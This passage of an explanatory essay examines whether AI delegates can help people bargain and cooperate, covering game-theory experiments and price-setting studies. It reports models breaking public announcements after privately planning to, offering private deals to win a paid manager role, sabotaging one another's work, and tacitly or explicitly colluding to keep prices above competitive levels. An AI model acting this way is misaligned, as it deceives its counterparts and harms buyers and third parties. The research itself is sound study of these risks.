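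In one of his examples, a delivery truck's delegate sees a price for entering each street, based on what the residents' delegates ask for putting up with diesel fumes. Suppose a detour would cost the truck $4, and 50 households each ask for 5 cents. The truck pays $2.50 and drives through. If one household has a child with asthma and asks for $3, the total is $5.45 and the truck goes around. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the delegates drop the price to zero. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses the same example in the plan for its *Scaling Trust* programme (2026). ARIA notes that nobody would draft a contract over two pence of pollution, so today either the street is closed to vehicles or residents breathe all the fumes.

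Krier applies the same approach to a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. The developer's delegate would have to find a price that every homeowner accepts. The residents would receive that compensation or, if the developer won't pay it, keep their view. He contrasts this with planning fights, where he thinks the side with more political influence wins.

### Free riders and holdouts

In the bakery example, each household agreed to pay $70. But 172 payments of $70 would cover the $12,000 fan, so a household that expects enough of its neighbours to pay can refuse and sleep just as well. If more than 28 households refuse, there isn't enough money for the fan and the noise continues. Krier writes that the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition in a nanosecond, but speed alone doesn't give any resident a reason to pay.

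Delegates could instead sign a conditional pledge, under which each household pays $60 only if all 200 do. A household that refuses then saves $60 but loses a fan worth $100 to it, so it no longer gains by refusing. People have trouble organising such a pledge, but delegates could do it easily. The pledge fails, however, if even one household sleeps through the noise and won't pay. Requiring only 180 households to pay, at about $67 each, solves that, but it brings back some of the temptation to let others pay. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of proposals from a research organisation, mentions a further remedy, the dominant assurance contract. An organiser promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if too few households pledge, so those who pledged gain even when the plan fails.

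Holdouts are harder to deal with. A holdout is someone who tries to get a larger share by refusing a deal that needs their consent. Suppose the households have a right to quiet and a quiet fan costs $30,000. The bakery could save $10,000 by paying each household $100 to accept the noise, but it needs all 200 to agree. If two of them demand $6,100 each, the total comes to $32,000 and the bakery buys the fan instead. The parties lose $10,000 of joint gains even if bargaining costs nothing.

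Krier's answer is a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept. Software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. He argues that homeowners would then have no reason to exaggerate, since doing so would risk making the deal fail without raising their payment.

This depends on how the software sets the price. Say 199 households would accept $100 and one, whose bedroom faces the fan, needs $120. If everyone receives the highest amount that anyone entered, the bakery pays $24,000. The household by the fan could gain $29 by entering $149 instead, and the bakery would still agree because the total, $29,800, is less than the cost of the fan. If the bakery instead named a price first and the software only checked that no household's minimum was higher, a household would gain nothing by lying. But if the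 bakery doesn't know about the bedroom and offers $110, the deal fails. Forethought accepts that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable because of impossibility theorems, of which Myerson and Satterthwaite's is the best known.

Krier also suggests charging people an annual fee based on the price they name. At 1 percent, a household demanding $6,100 would pay $61 a year and one asking for $100 would pay $1. People who bluff would pay more, but so would a night-shift worker whose sleep really is worth $6,100. Krier would also make groups that block a project compensate everyone who loses as a result, such as people who would have had lower rents. Delegates would add up these small losses, which nobody now counts.

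He stresses that such clubs can be voluntary, but someone who plans to hold out has no reason to join a club that would charge them for it. Oklahoma's law on oil fields solved this problem by compelling reluctant firms to join. Cheaper bargaining does weaken holdouts when the other side has alternatives. A developer whose delegate is negotiating over ten sites at once can drop the one with the stubborn owner. The bakery can't do this because it has only one set of neighbours.

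### Starting rights and unequal delegates

Coase wrote that people can't bargain until they know who is liable for what. Krier agrees and calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice. In the first bakery example, the households pay $14,000 under one law and the bakery pays $12,000 under the other. The starting rights can also change what the parties agree to, because people who need money accept less. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. For the same reason, street prices would probably send more trucks through poorer neighbourhoods.

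Krier would start from existing law and leave any changes to democratic politics. He would also have people decide some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of payments. But people would first have to agree on which questions to decide that way, and cheaper bargaining doesn't settle that.

People can also use their rights to extort others. Coase conceded that a rancher who doesn't have to pay for damage might keep extra cattle to get a larger payment from the farmer for removing them. He thought this wouldn't change the final size of the herd. That may be right for two neighbours, but a delegate could try the same trick on thousands of people with almost no effort.

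Another worry is that rich people will have better delegates. As described earlier, Anthropic found that people represented by a weaker model got worse prices. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that $10,000 of legal work might one day cost pennies. In the meantime, he suggests public vouchers for delegates, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. These would be generous for matters such as health care and voting, but not for disputes over garage parking.

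Shahidi and colleagues argue that the best human negotiators are expensive partly because they are scarce, while anyone can copy software for almost nothing. But if a delegate bargains better with more computing power, they add, its price could rise with the stakes, and people who can afford more would do better. In the bakery example, unequal delegates would mostly affect how the parties split the gains, since a household with a weaker delegate might pay $90 instead of $70 and still be better off than with the noise.

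### Cheaper search and crowded markets

Most deals are between buyers and sellers, and Shahidi and colleagues concentrate on those. AI delegates can collect quotes from many sellers at once, read every review and keep watching for a better offer. Some projects also become worth attempting, because someone who would never have spent a weekend comparing plumbers can have a delegate do it.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect bargaining to change. Standard models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is valuable. A delegate uses computing power instead of a person's time, so it can run many negotiations at once and continue them for longer. For example, it could start haggling over a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Delegates might close some of the used-car deals that Larsen found professionals failed to close by telephone. They might also prolong standoffs, since a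 delegate that loses nothing by waiting has less reason to give way.

Delegates could also make better matching systems practical. Deferred acceptance, a procedure economists have known since 1962, pairs members of two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. It requires each participant to rank all the options, and few people would rank thousands of jobs. A delegate could work out a ranking from a description of what its principal wants.

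Delegates that make bargaining easier also create new work. A delegate can write and send a tailored job application with almost no effort from the applicant, but the employer still has to read it. If 1,000 job seekers go from 5 applications each to 100, employers receive 100,000 applications instead of 5,000 for the same number of jobs. Employers also learn less from each application about who is really interested, because applying takes so little effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging fees or limiting how much each user can send, which would offset some of the savings from using delegates.

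Fake participants are another problem. If the bakery had to compensate its neighbours, somebody could invent 50 extra households and collect for all of them. Shahidi and colleagues discuss identity checks such as digital IDs and iris scans. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare to defeat good delegates. Many economists expected prices for the same product to converge as the internet made search easier, but this largely didn't happen. A delegate supplied by a shopping platform may also steer its user towards whatever benefits the platform.

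### Building the tools

Forethought proposes technologies that it thinks people could start building with today's AI. For group decisions, an AI system would interview 3 to 300 people separately, map where they disagree and propose compromises until most of them approve. For negotiations, each side would have its own delegate, and the delegates would talk through a neutral mediator that can hear confidential facts without passing them on. Another system would search people's stated wishes to find possible partners they don't know about.

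Forethought says that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations need, or reliably train an AI delegate to serve its user's real interests instead of flattering the user. A system that knows what everyone wants would also be useful for surveillance. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small disputes, such as those over an office thermostat. It expects wealthy users to benefit first unless governments and charities step in.

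ARIA has a programme of nearly £50 million to fund tools that would let delegates find each other, negotiate and check that the other side has complied, without a central platform in control. It wants a delegate to work out what its principal wants to keep private, agree on terms with the other side, choose or design a secure way to carry them out, and report back in a form the principal can check. The programme focuses on coordination and leaves it to the AI industry to make delegates smarter or more faithful, because ARIA thinks useful progress is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" ones.

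ARIA plans to test the tools in a UK Arena, where delegates will run small businesses that trade, make payments and sell real products. It will score competing delegates on how much they achieve and how well they protect confidential information, while other teams try to trick the delegates. The Arena was due to open in the third quarter of 2026, but ARIA now expects it to open in early 2027.

### Enforcement and the state

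If the households pay the bakery $14,000, somebody has to check that the new fan is quiet. Krier suggests automatic escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the bakery has done its part. A microphone could measure the noise and trigger the payment. But the bakery might tamper with the microphone. ARIA is funding research on how a delegate could tell whether a sensor reading is authentic.

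Forethought proposes AI arbitrators for cases where the parties disagree about what happened. An arbitrator would take evidence from both sides in private, explain its decision and release what is held in escrow. Either side could pay a small fee for a second look, then a larger one for a human review, and could finally go to court. Forethought says AI systems can't yet deal with conflicting digital evidence about real events, and that courts may not recognise the arbitrators' decisions. It suggests first running an AI arbitrator alongside human ones, with only the humans' decisions counting.

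Krier doesn't expect any of this to replace the state. Someone has to define property rights, and courts have to make a truck company pay the fees its delegate agreed to. Bargaining also can't stop someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, because such a person isn't looking for a deal. He thinks governments should forbid risks of that size.

The state can break its own promises too. Krier takes up the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people in power can't credibly promise not to exploit that power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that public records of every deal and automated audits would give rulers more to lose by cheating. That would discourage some of them, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a government that was willing to accept the consequences.

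## The sceptical case: delegates inherit their principals' conflicts

Readable programs and cheaper bargaining both work by changing the situation the parties face. Sceptics doubt that a delegate adds anything if the situation stays the same. Suppose firm A in the oil game hands its lease to a delegate and tells it to earn as much for A as it can. The payoffs haven't changed, so a faithful delegate defects for the same reason A would. B's delegate does the same, and each firm earns 1. A delegate that cooperated out of kindness would earn A less, so principals have a reason to replace kind delegates with ones that defect.

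Greater skill doesn't help and can make matters worse. In a game called the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 earn 5 each, but a seller who thinks one step ahead names 4 and earns 6. The other seller can work this out and name 4 too, and then naming 3 earns 5 instead of 4. The same reasoning takes them down to 2, where each earns 2 and neither gains by changing. Two careless sellers might have stayed at 5.

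Institutions can make cooperation worthwhile, as contracts and mediators did in the oil game. But people invented these institutions and use them every day. If two firms cooperate under an enforceable contract without using delegates, and two delegates fail to cooperate without a contract, the sceptic concludes that cooperation depends on the contract rather than on the delegates.

Programs that read each other are the hardest case for this argument, since people can't inspect each other's minds. Sceptics can answer that reading programs also depends on an institution, because somebody has to guarantee that the program a delegate reads is the one that will run. Without that guarantee, the delegates are in the situation Katz analysed, where secret instructions change nothing.

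### What models do without an institution

Tewolde and colleagues tested language models in a way that bears directly on this argument, because they kept the models and the games fixed and changed only the institution. They used the Traveler's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0.
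- **Public goods game.** Each of three players has 1 point to keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes a point gets only half of it back, so each does better by keeping it. Yet all three earn 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
- **Trust game.** An investor has put $1 into a business and can add $4 more. The business quadruples the money, and its owner either splits the proceeds or keeps them. With full investment and an even split, each gets 10. But the owner always earns more by keeping everything, so a wary investor holds back the $4, and each ends up with 4.

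The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers chose them partly to limit costs, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and replaced the names of the games and actions with neutral labels, so that the models couldn't simply recall a textbook answer. The models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

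The recent models defected almost every time when they met only once. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point in about 80 percent of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it earned 0.72 on average, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by defecting. Its cooperation may have been a mistake, because GPT-4o sometimes identified the better action in its written reasoning but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

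Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to the best-performing delegate. On the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier, the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o disappeared from the population. This matches the sceptics' prediction about kind delegates.

### Four institutions compared

The researchers next added each institution in turn. Under repetition, players had an 80 percent chance of playing again after each round and could see the last three rounds. The researchers tested two versions of reputation. In one, each player saw its new partners' recent records. In the other, it also saw the records of those partners' earlier partners, and so on.

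For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a set of payments, and the group voted and played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if the players accepted it. This requirement matters because, according to an earlier theoretical result that Tewolde and colleagues cite, players who can only promise payments one-sidedly will still fail to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

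The table shows the scores. The columns for single games put the paper's average payoffs on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Institution | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not run |
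| Reputation (longer chain of records) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not run |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Every institution did better than having no institution, but their ranking is less certain. The paper gives margins of error of 0.037 for contracts, 0.082 for mediation and 0.141 for repetition, so the ranges for institutions next to each other in the ranking overlap. Contracts were the only institution that scored above 0.7 in every game. Repetition worked well in the two simplest games, but much less well with a third player or with several prices to choose from.

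In theory, all four institutions can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde suggests that some institutions may be easier to understand than others. A contract changes the payoffs directly, and a mediator leaves a model to choose only whether to hand over the decision, whereas a partner's record has to be interpreted before a model can use it. He also warns that the experiment tested only particular versions of each institution. Voting may have helped mediation and contracts, and reputation might have worked better if the models could have agreed on what counts as bad behaviour.

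One good proposal was often enough, because the other players could vote for it. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation a player's best choice whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' contracts did so only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

One side can get a bad deal even when the average payoff across players is high. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen earned 1.78, more than it would have earned under full cooperation. The contracts moved points from one player to another, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under them. Claude's result varied widely between runs, so a few very bad contracts may explain it. Still, a principal could lose by sending a delegate that accepts whatever contract the others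 propose.

The score also leaves out effects on people outside the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a score of 1 means that neither seller undercuts the other. The sellers gain, but their customers would be better off with a score of 0.

Selection had the opposite effect under the institutions of repetition, mediation and contracts. Models that defected earned less and became rarer, so the share of the possible gains rose to at least 0.99. The researchers couldn't run this test for reputation, where partners change every round.

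### When partners change

The score was 0.587 when the same players met repeatedly. It fell to 0.321 when they changed partners and could see each other's records, and to 0.227 when they could see a longer chain of records. This is a problem for the optimistic case, because most trade in a large market is between strangers, and online marketplaces rely on ratings to make that trade work.

The models seemed to have trouble reasoning about reputation. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, before any player had a record, the models other than Gemini kept their points or cut their prices 50 to 100 percent of the time. Models also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. If the partner had defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in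 58 percent of their written reasoning.

In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely. Theory predicts the opposite, because a player who doesn't expect to play again has less reason to protect its reputation. People may handle reputation better, since an earlier experiment using a rather different game found that human players were more generous with changing partners.

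### Can resemblance replace an institution?

Resemblance might be an advantage that only delegates have, because two principals could use the same model as their delegate, but no two people are copies of each other. Kundu and colleagues found that most language models cooperate when told that their opponent is very similar to them, and defect when told that it isn't. Their choices also seemed to depend on payoffs, since most models started cooperating at lower similarity scores when the researchers increased what a cooperator gives the other player.

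In a real market, somebody would have to work out the score. Kundu and colleagues did this for five models, using 150 questions from each of four existing tests, which covered personality, moral choices, expert knowledge, and puzzles about decision theory. For each pair of models, they either calculated a score, usually from how often the answers agreed, or asked each model to judge the other's answers and reasoning. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the score.

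| Test | Gains captured with a calculated score | Gains captured when models judged each other |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Decision puzzles | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 0.02 | 0.62 |

In the last row, cooperation depended heavily on who scored the models' similarity. The models gave quite different answers to the expert questions, so their calculated scores were low and almost all of them defected. When the models judged each other, they still rated themselves as highly similar and mostly cooperated.

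Kundu and colleagues rank the better calculated scores second among the institutions, just above mediation, but this appears to compare results from one game with averages over four. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, with the same payoffs, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so similarity would come fourth. The models also differed, so any ranking is rough.

Some of the cooperation had nothing to do with similarity. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, the two models that recognised scores based on coin tosses and dice as noise, still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100 percent. Some models cooperated much less when the score was worded as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Similarity also did little to help when there were more than two players.

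A more skilled delegate might ignore scores like these and go back to defecting. Kundu and colleagues accept that this cooperation may not last if future models look more closely at where a score comes from. But they also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which the company's more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. Such models might ignore a meaningless score and still cooperate with a true copy.

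### Announcements that bind nobody

Delegates could also tell each other what they plan to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

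One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill. Each earns 3 if they all order the cheap meal and 2 if they all order the expensive one. A single diner who orders the expensive meal earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each, because they pay most of the extra cost. When all the diners were GPT-5.2, they broke 96.7 percent of their announcements. They announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. In more than 90 percent of these cases, the model had already planned privately to break its promise. But the researchers had asked each model to plan its action and announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

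Breaking an announcement doesn't always harm the others. Groups of Llama models broke 98.4 percent of their announcements in the same game, but they did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 on average.

The same model could be honest in one game and dishonest in another. Claude never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others gains nothing. It broke 61.9 percent of its announcements in a game where one player had to take a loss to save the whole group and each preferred that someone else do it. This is roughly what we would expect if delegates inherit their principals' incentives. But Llama kept about 90 percent of its announcements in a game about overfishing a lake, where breaking them would have increased its reward.

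When different models played together, some earned much less than others. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama model among four GPT models earned 0.82 a round, while the GPT models earned 2.37. Among four Claude models, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the other models announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. Letting Llama announce last made things worse, perhaps because it then had more announcements to act on. The gap lasted through all ten rounds, but it was small in most of the other games.

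Claude and GPT did learn to be honest with each other, but they kept defecting. In the first round, both announced the cheap meal about 90 percent of the time and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their earnings stayed at 2.

### Groups with a manager

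*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the models in a larger public goods game with an optional manager. Five players each receive 20 tokens a round, and each token put into the pool returns 0.32 tokens to every player. The manager sees each player's contribution and has 10 tokens for punishments and 10 for rewards. Each token the manager spends takes 3 from a player or gives them 3. The researchers ran each version five times, for 20 rounds each time.

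Without a manager or any communication, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in nearly every round, Grok 3 in 16 percent of rounds, and Qwen Plus never. These figures overstate cooperation, because any contribution above zero counts and Claude gave only half its tokens. They also vary between experiments, with Gemini 2.5 Flash contributing in 96 percent of cases in one test without communication and 55.5 percent in another.

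With a manager, Grok contributed in every round, and Qwen in 56 to 76 percent of them, depending on how the group got its manager. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager, but the managed groups could also talk to each other and the baseline groups couldn't. In a separate experiment, where groups could talk but had no manager, Grok contributed in 95 percent of rounds and Qwen in 62 percent. Talking may therefore account for most of the improvement. These players talked publicly and would meet again in the next round. When players could only send private messages, Gemini's rate dropped from 55.5 to 31.5 percent.

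Groups that mixed the models give better evidence of the manager's effect, because all of them could talk. Those with an elected manager cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without a manager, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mixture that included Qwen, and hardly changed in the one mixture that didn't. On their own, four Claude models could keep a single Qwen contributing, but cooperation declined towards the end in groups with both Qwen and Grok.

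Under managers, Qwen still broke 13 to 33 percent of its promises. When the manager's job paid 5 tokens a round, all the models except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep it, including three that had made no such deals before the salary. Most models broke more promises when punishments were anonymous. Groups made up of one model never voted out a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 8.3 percent of theirs. Sceptics can point out that these delegates seem to need the same institutions as people and to abuse them in similar ways.

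### The optimists' reply

Optimists can accept all these results and use them to work out which institutions delegates need. Tewolde thinks good infrastructure can make cooperation the rational choice even when delegates have different values. People could already use contracts in most of these situations, but contracts are often not worth the trouble of negotiating. The models proposed, voted on and accepted one within a few messages, whereas the oil firms at Prentice took nine years to agree. If delegates make contracts that easy, two hundred neighbours could have one with a noisy bakery, and roommates could have one about the dishes.

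More skilled delegates are better at finding a profitable defection when there is one, but the same skill helps them find the cooperative choice when an institution makes that more profitable. With a mediator, Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini captured between 0.76 and 0.87 of the possible gains, while the older GPT-4o captured 0.24.

Sceptics can answer that these experiments supplied the parts of an institution that are hard to build. The researchers' software enforced every contract, each mediator did what it had announced, and players saw accurate records, though only of recent rounds. Everyone also knew everyone else's payoffs. In the oil fields, agreement was hard largely because the firms couldn't trust each other's estimates of what a lease was worth, and faster drafting wouldn't have changed that. Wyse and colleagues have let models write their own contracts, but an automatic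 system carried out the terms there too.

None of these studies compared people and delegates using the same institution at the same cost, so none can show that delegates do better than people would. The dispute is now about which costs delegates reduce. If delegates only make contracts cheaper to write, they will help mainly where a court or a platform can already tell who broke the terms, as with a missed payment. To help firms that share an oil reservoir, they would also have to make it cheaper to find out what a lease is worth and how much the other firms are pumping.

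## The warning about collusion: cooperation that harms everyone else

If delegates made it easier to see what other firms are doing, oil firms could stop each other from overpumping, but shops could also stop each other from cutting prices. Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, and a delegate that considers only its own side's payoffs can't distinguish it from other cooperation.

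Suppose firms A and B are petrol stations on the same road. Cooperating now means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting. The payoffs are the same as in the oil game: 3 each if both keep prices high, 1 each if both cut them, and, if only one cuts, 5 for that station and 0 for the other. When both keep prices high instead of cutting them, they gain 4 in total, which drivers pay for through higher prices.

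Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, so colluding sellers have to deter each other from cutting prices. Some tools that could help delegates cooperate would also let them do this. For example, two stations that submitted identical copy programs could both keep their prices high. But most of the evidence so far concerns a simpler method that economists call tacit collusion, in which the sellers never make an agreement. Each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut with cuts of their own.

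### When high prices last

Suppose each station keeps its price high until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. Let δ (delta) be how much a station values the next round's earnings compared with this round's. If δ is 0.8, earning 1 in the next round is worth 0.8 now, and earning 1 the round after that is worth 0.64.

A station that never cuts earns 3 in every round, which is worth

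3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A station that cuts its price earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The stations can therefore sustain high prices if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the general formula for this threshold, which gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) here, and show that the threshold rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold, because undercutting a very expensive rival wins more customers.

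Delegates can make the condition easier to meet by changing prices more often. A station with urgent debts might value $1 a year from now at 40 cents. If the stations reset their prices once a year, δ is 0.4 and high prices collapse. If they reset them every month, δ is about 0.93 (the twelfth root of 0.4), because a station that cuts its price has only a month before the other responds. High prices can then last, even though the station is no more patient.

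Sellers also have to notice a price cut before they can punish it. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ in each round, Keppo and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 2/(2 + 2ρ) for the petrol stations. This is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.67 if the rival notices half of all cuts, and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. So the indebted station that resets its price monthly would keep its price high even if the other station noticed only one cut in ten. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that researchers described the link between automatic repricing, monitoring and retaliation as early as 1999, and cites a 2016 finding that repricing software was already widespread on Amazon's marketplace.

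The condition shows only that high prices can last. Sellers who never talk still have to find their way to them.

### Learning programs and petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs can collude. They had sellers in a simulated market set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged. It sometimes picks a price at random, but less often as it learns.

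The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no seller would gain by changing its own price in a single round. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers changed the number of sellers or gave them different costs.

Other economists disagree about what this means. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites several studies that attribute the high prices to the way the programs learn. If they are right, a firm could profit by installing a better program, and competition might return. But if the programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts, a better program would also have reason to keep its prices high. Q-learning was also hard to use in practice, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily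 exploit the resulting program.

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where software that sets petrol prices became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues didn't know which stations had adopted it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. Most came at about the time the software spread. A station might adopt software because its margins are already changing, so they used decisions by the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect on margins.

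An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, and only where a station had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent if both did. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version, which found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If the software simply helped a station find a better price, we would expect a single adopter to gain too. The pattern looks more like sellers that have stopped undercutting each other, although price data can't show what the software was doing.

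### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need Q-learning's long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two sellers in a simulated market for 300 rounds and had GPT-4 set each seller's price. Each unit cost $1 to supply. The competitive price was $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged $1.92. Each model saw the prices of the previous 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the other seller was a computer. The models could not message each other.

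The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the model should not undermine profit. The other noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the most the two sellers could have earned together. A merchant could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

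To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the models' written plans. Of 239 sentences about price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the runs to an early round, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The model set substantially higher prices, which suggests that worry about price wars was one cause of the high prices and not just an explanation added afterwards. The models also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with lower prices for several rounds, much as the Q-learning programs had.

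In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was $1.79. Each seller earned about 27.2 a round, compared with 22.3 at competitive prices and 33.8 at the single owner's price, so the sellers captured about 43 percent of the joint gains from colluding.

Under the experiment's demand formula, if both sellers moved from the competitive price to the price a single owner would charge, together they would earn about $23 more each round. Buyers would lose about $39, measured as the drop in the difference between what their purchases are worth to them and what they pay. Buyers lose more than the sellers gain because sales fall from about 94 units to 73, and nobody benefits from the purchases that no longer happen.

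### Larger groups of sellers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar market with three to eight sellers, all paying the same wholesale price. When the models had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, the models had agreed on minimum prices. Without any channel, they watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. If rivals match every price cut at once, a seller gains no customers by cutting.

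Anthropic thinks sellers running on the same model may collude easily because they tend to act alike. It doesn't report prices for this experiment, so it's unclear how much buyers would have paid. In another experiment in the same report, models given incompatible instructions for a shared piece of software sabotaged one another's work, although some later agreed on a truce.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that sellers can drift into high prices without a way to communicate. But Keppo and colleagues argue that most experiments make collusion too easy because the sellers are identical, unlike real competitors. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, in a market with the same costs and demand as Fish and colleagues'. They changed one feature at a time and ran each variation 10 times, for up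 to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| Two that care only about the current round | $1.47 | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one that cares only about the current round | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| One sees the other's past prices, the other sees only its own | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
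| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | $1.47 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The first two rows fit the threshold condition. "Patient" sellers were told to use a δ of 0.95, and the others a δ of 0. Fish and colleagues had tried a vaguer instruction, that earlier profit is better than later profit, and it hardly changed prices.

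Differences between sellers helped buyers, but some helped much more than others. Using a larger and a smaller version of one model made almost no difference, because the larger one settled on a high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues likewise found that two sellers with different instructions still charged more than the competitive price. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program helped buyers more, because the program did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady.

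Adding sellers helped less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They compare every result with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, so they report that five sellers, at $1.51, charged only 3 percent too much. Under their own demand formula, competition among five sellers would bring the price down to about $1.31, as the table shows. The five sellers never settled on a common price, and $1.51 is an average of the lowest price in each run, so even the cheapest seller charged well above the competitive price. Three sellers charged $2.00, the same price one owner of all three would have charged.

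A newer model also colluded more strongly. Keppo and colleagues ran some of the tests five times each with GPT-5-mini, and two patient sellers charged $2.31, more than a single owner would have. When one couldn't see the other's past prices, the average was still $2.09, 42 percent above the competitive price.

### Can instructions or penalties stop it?

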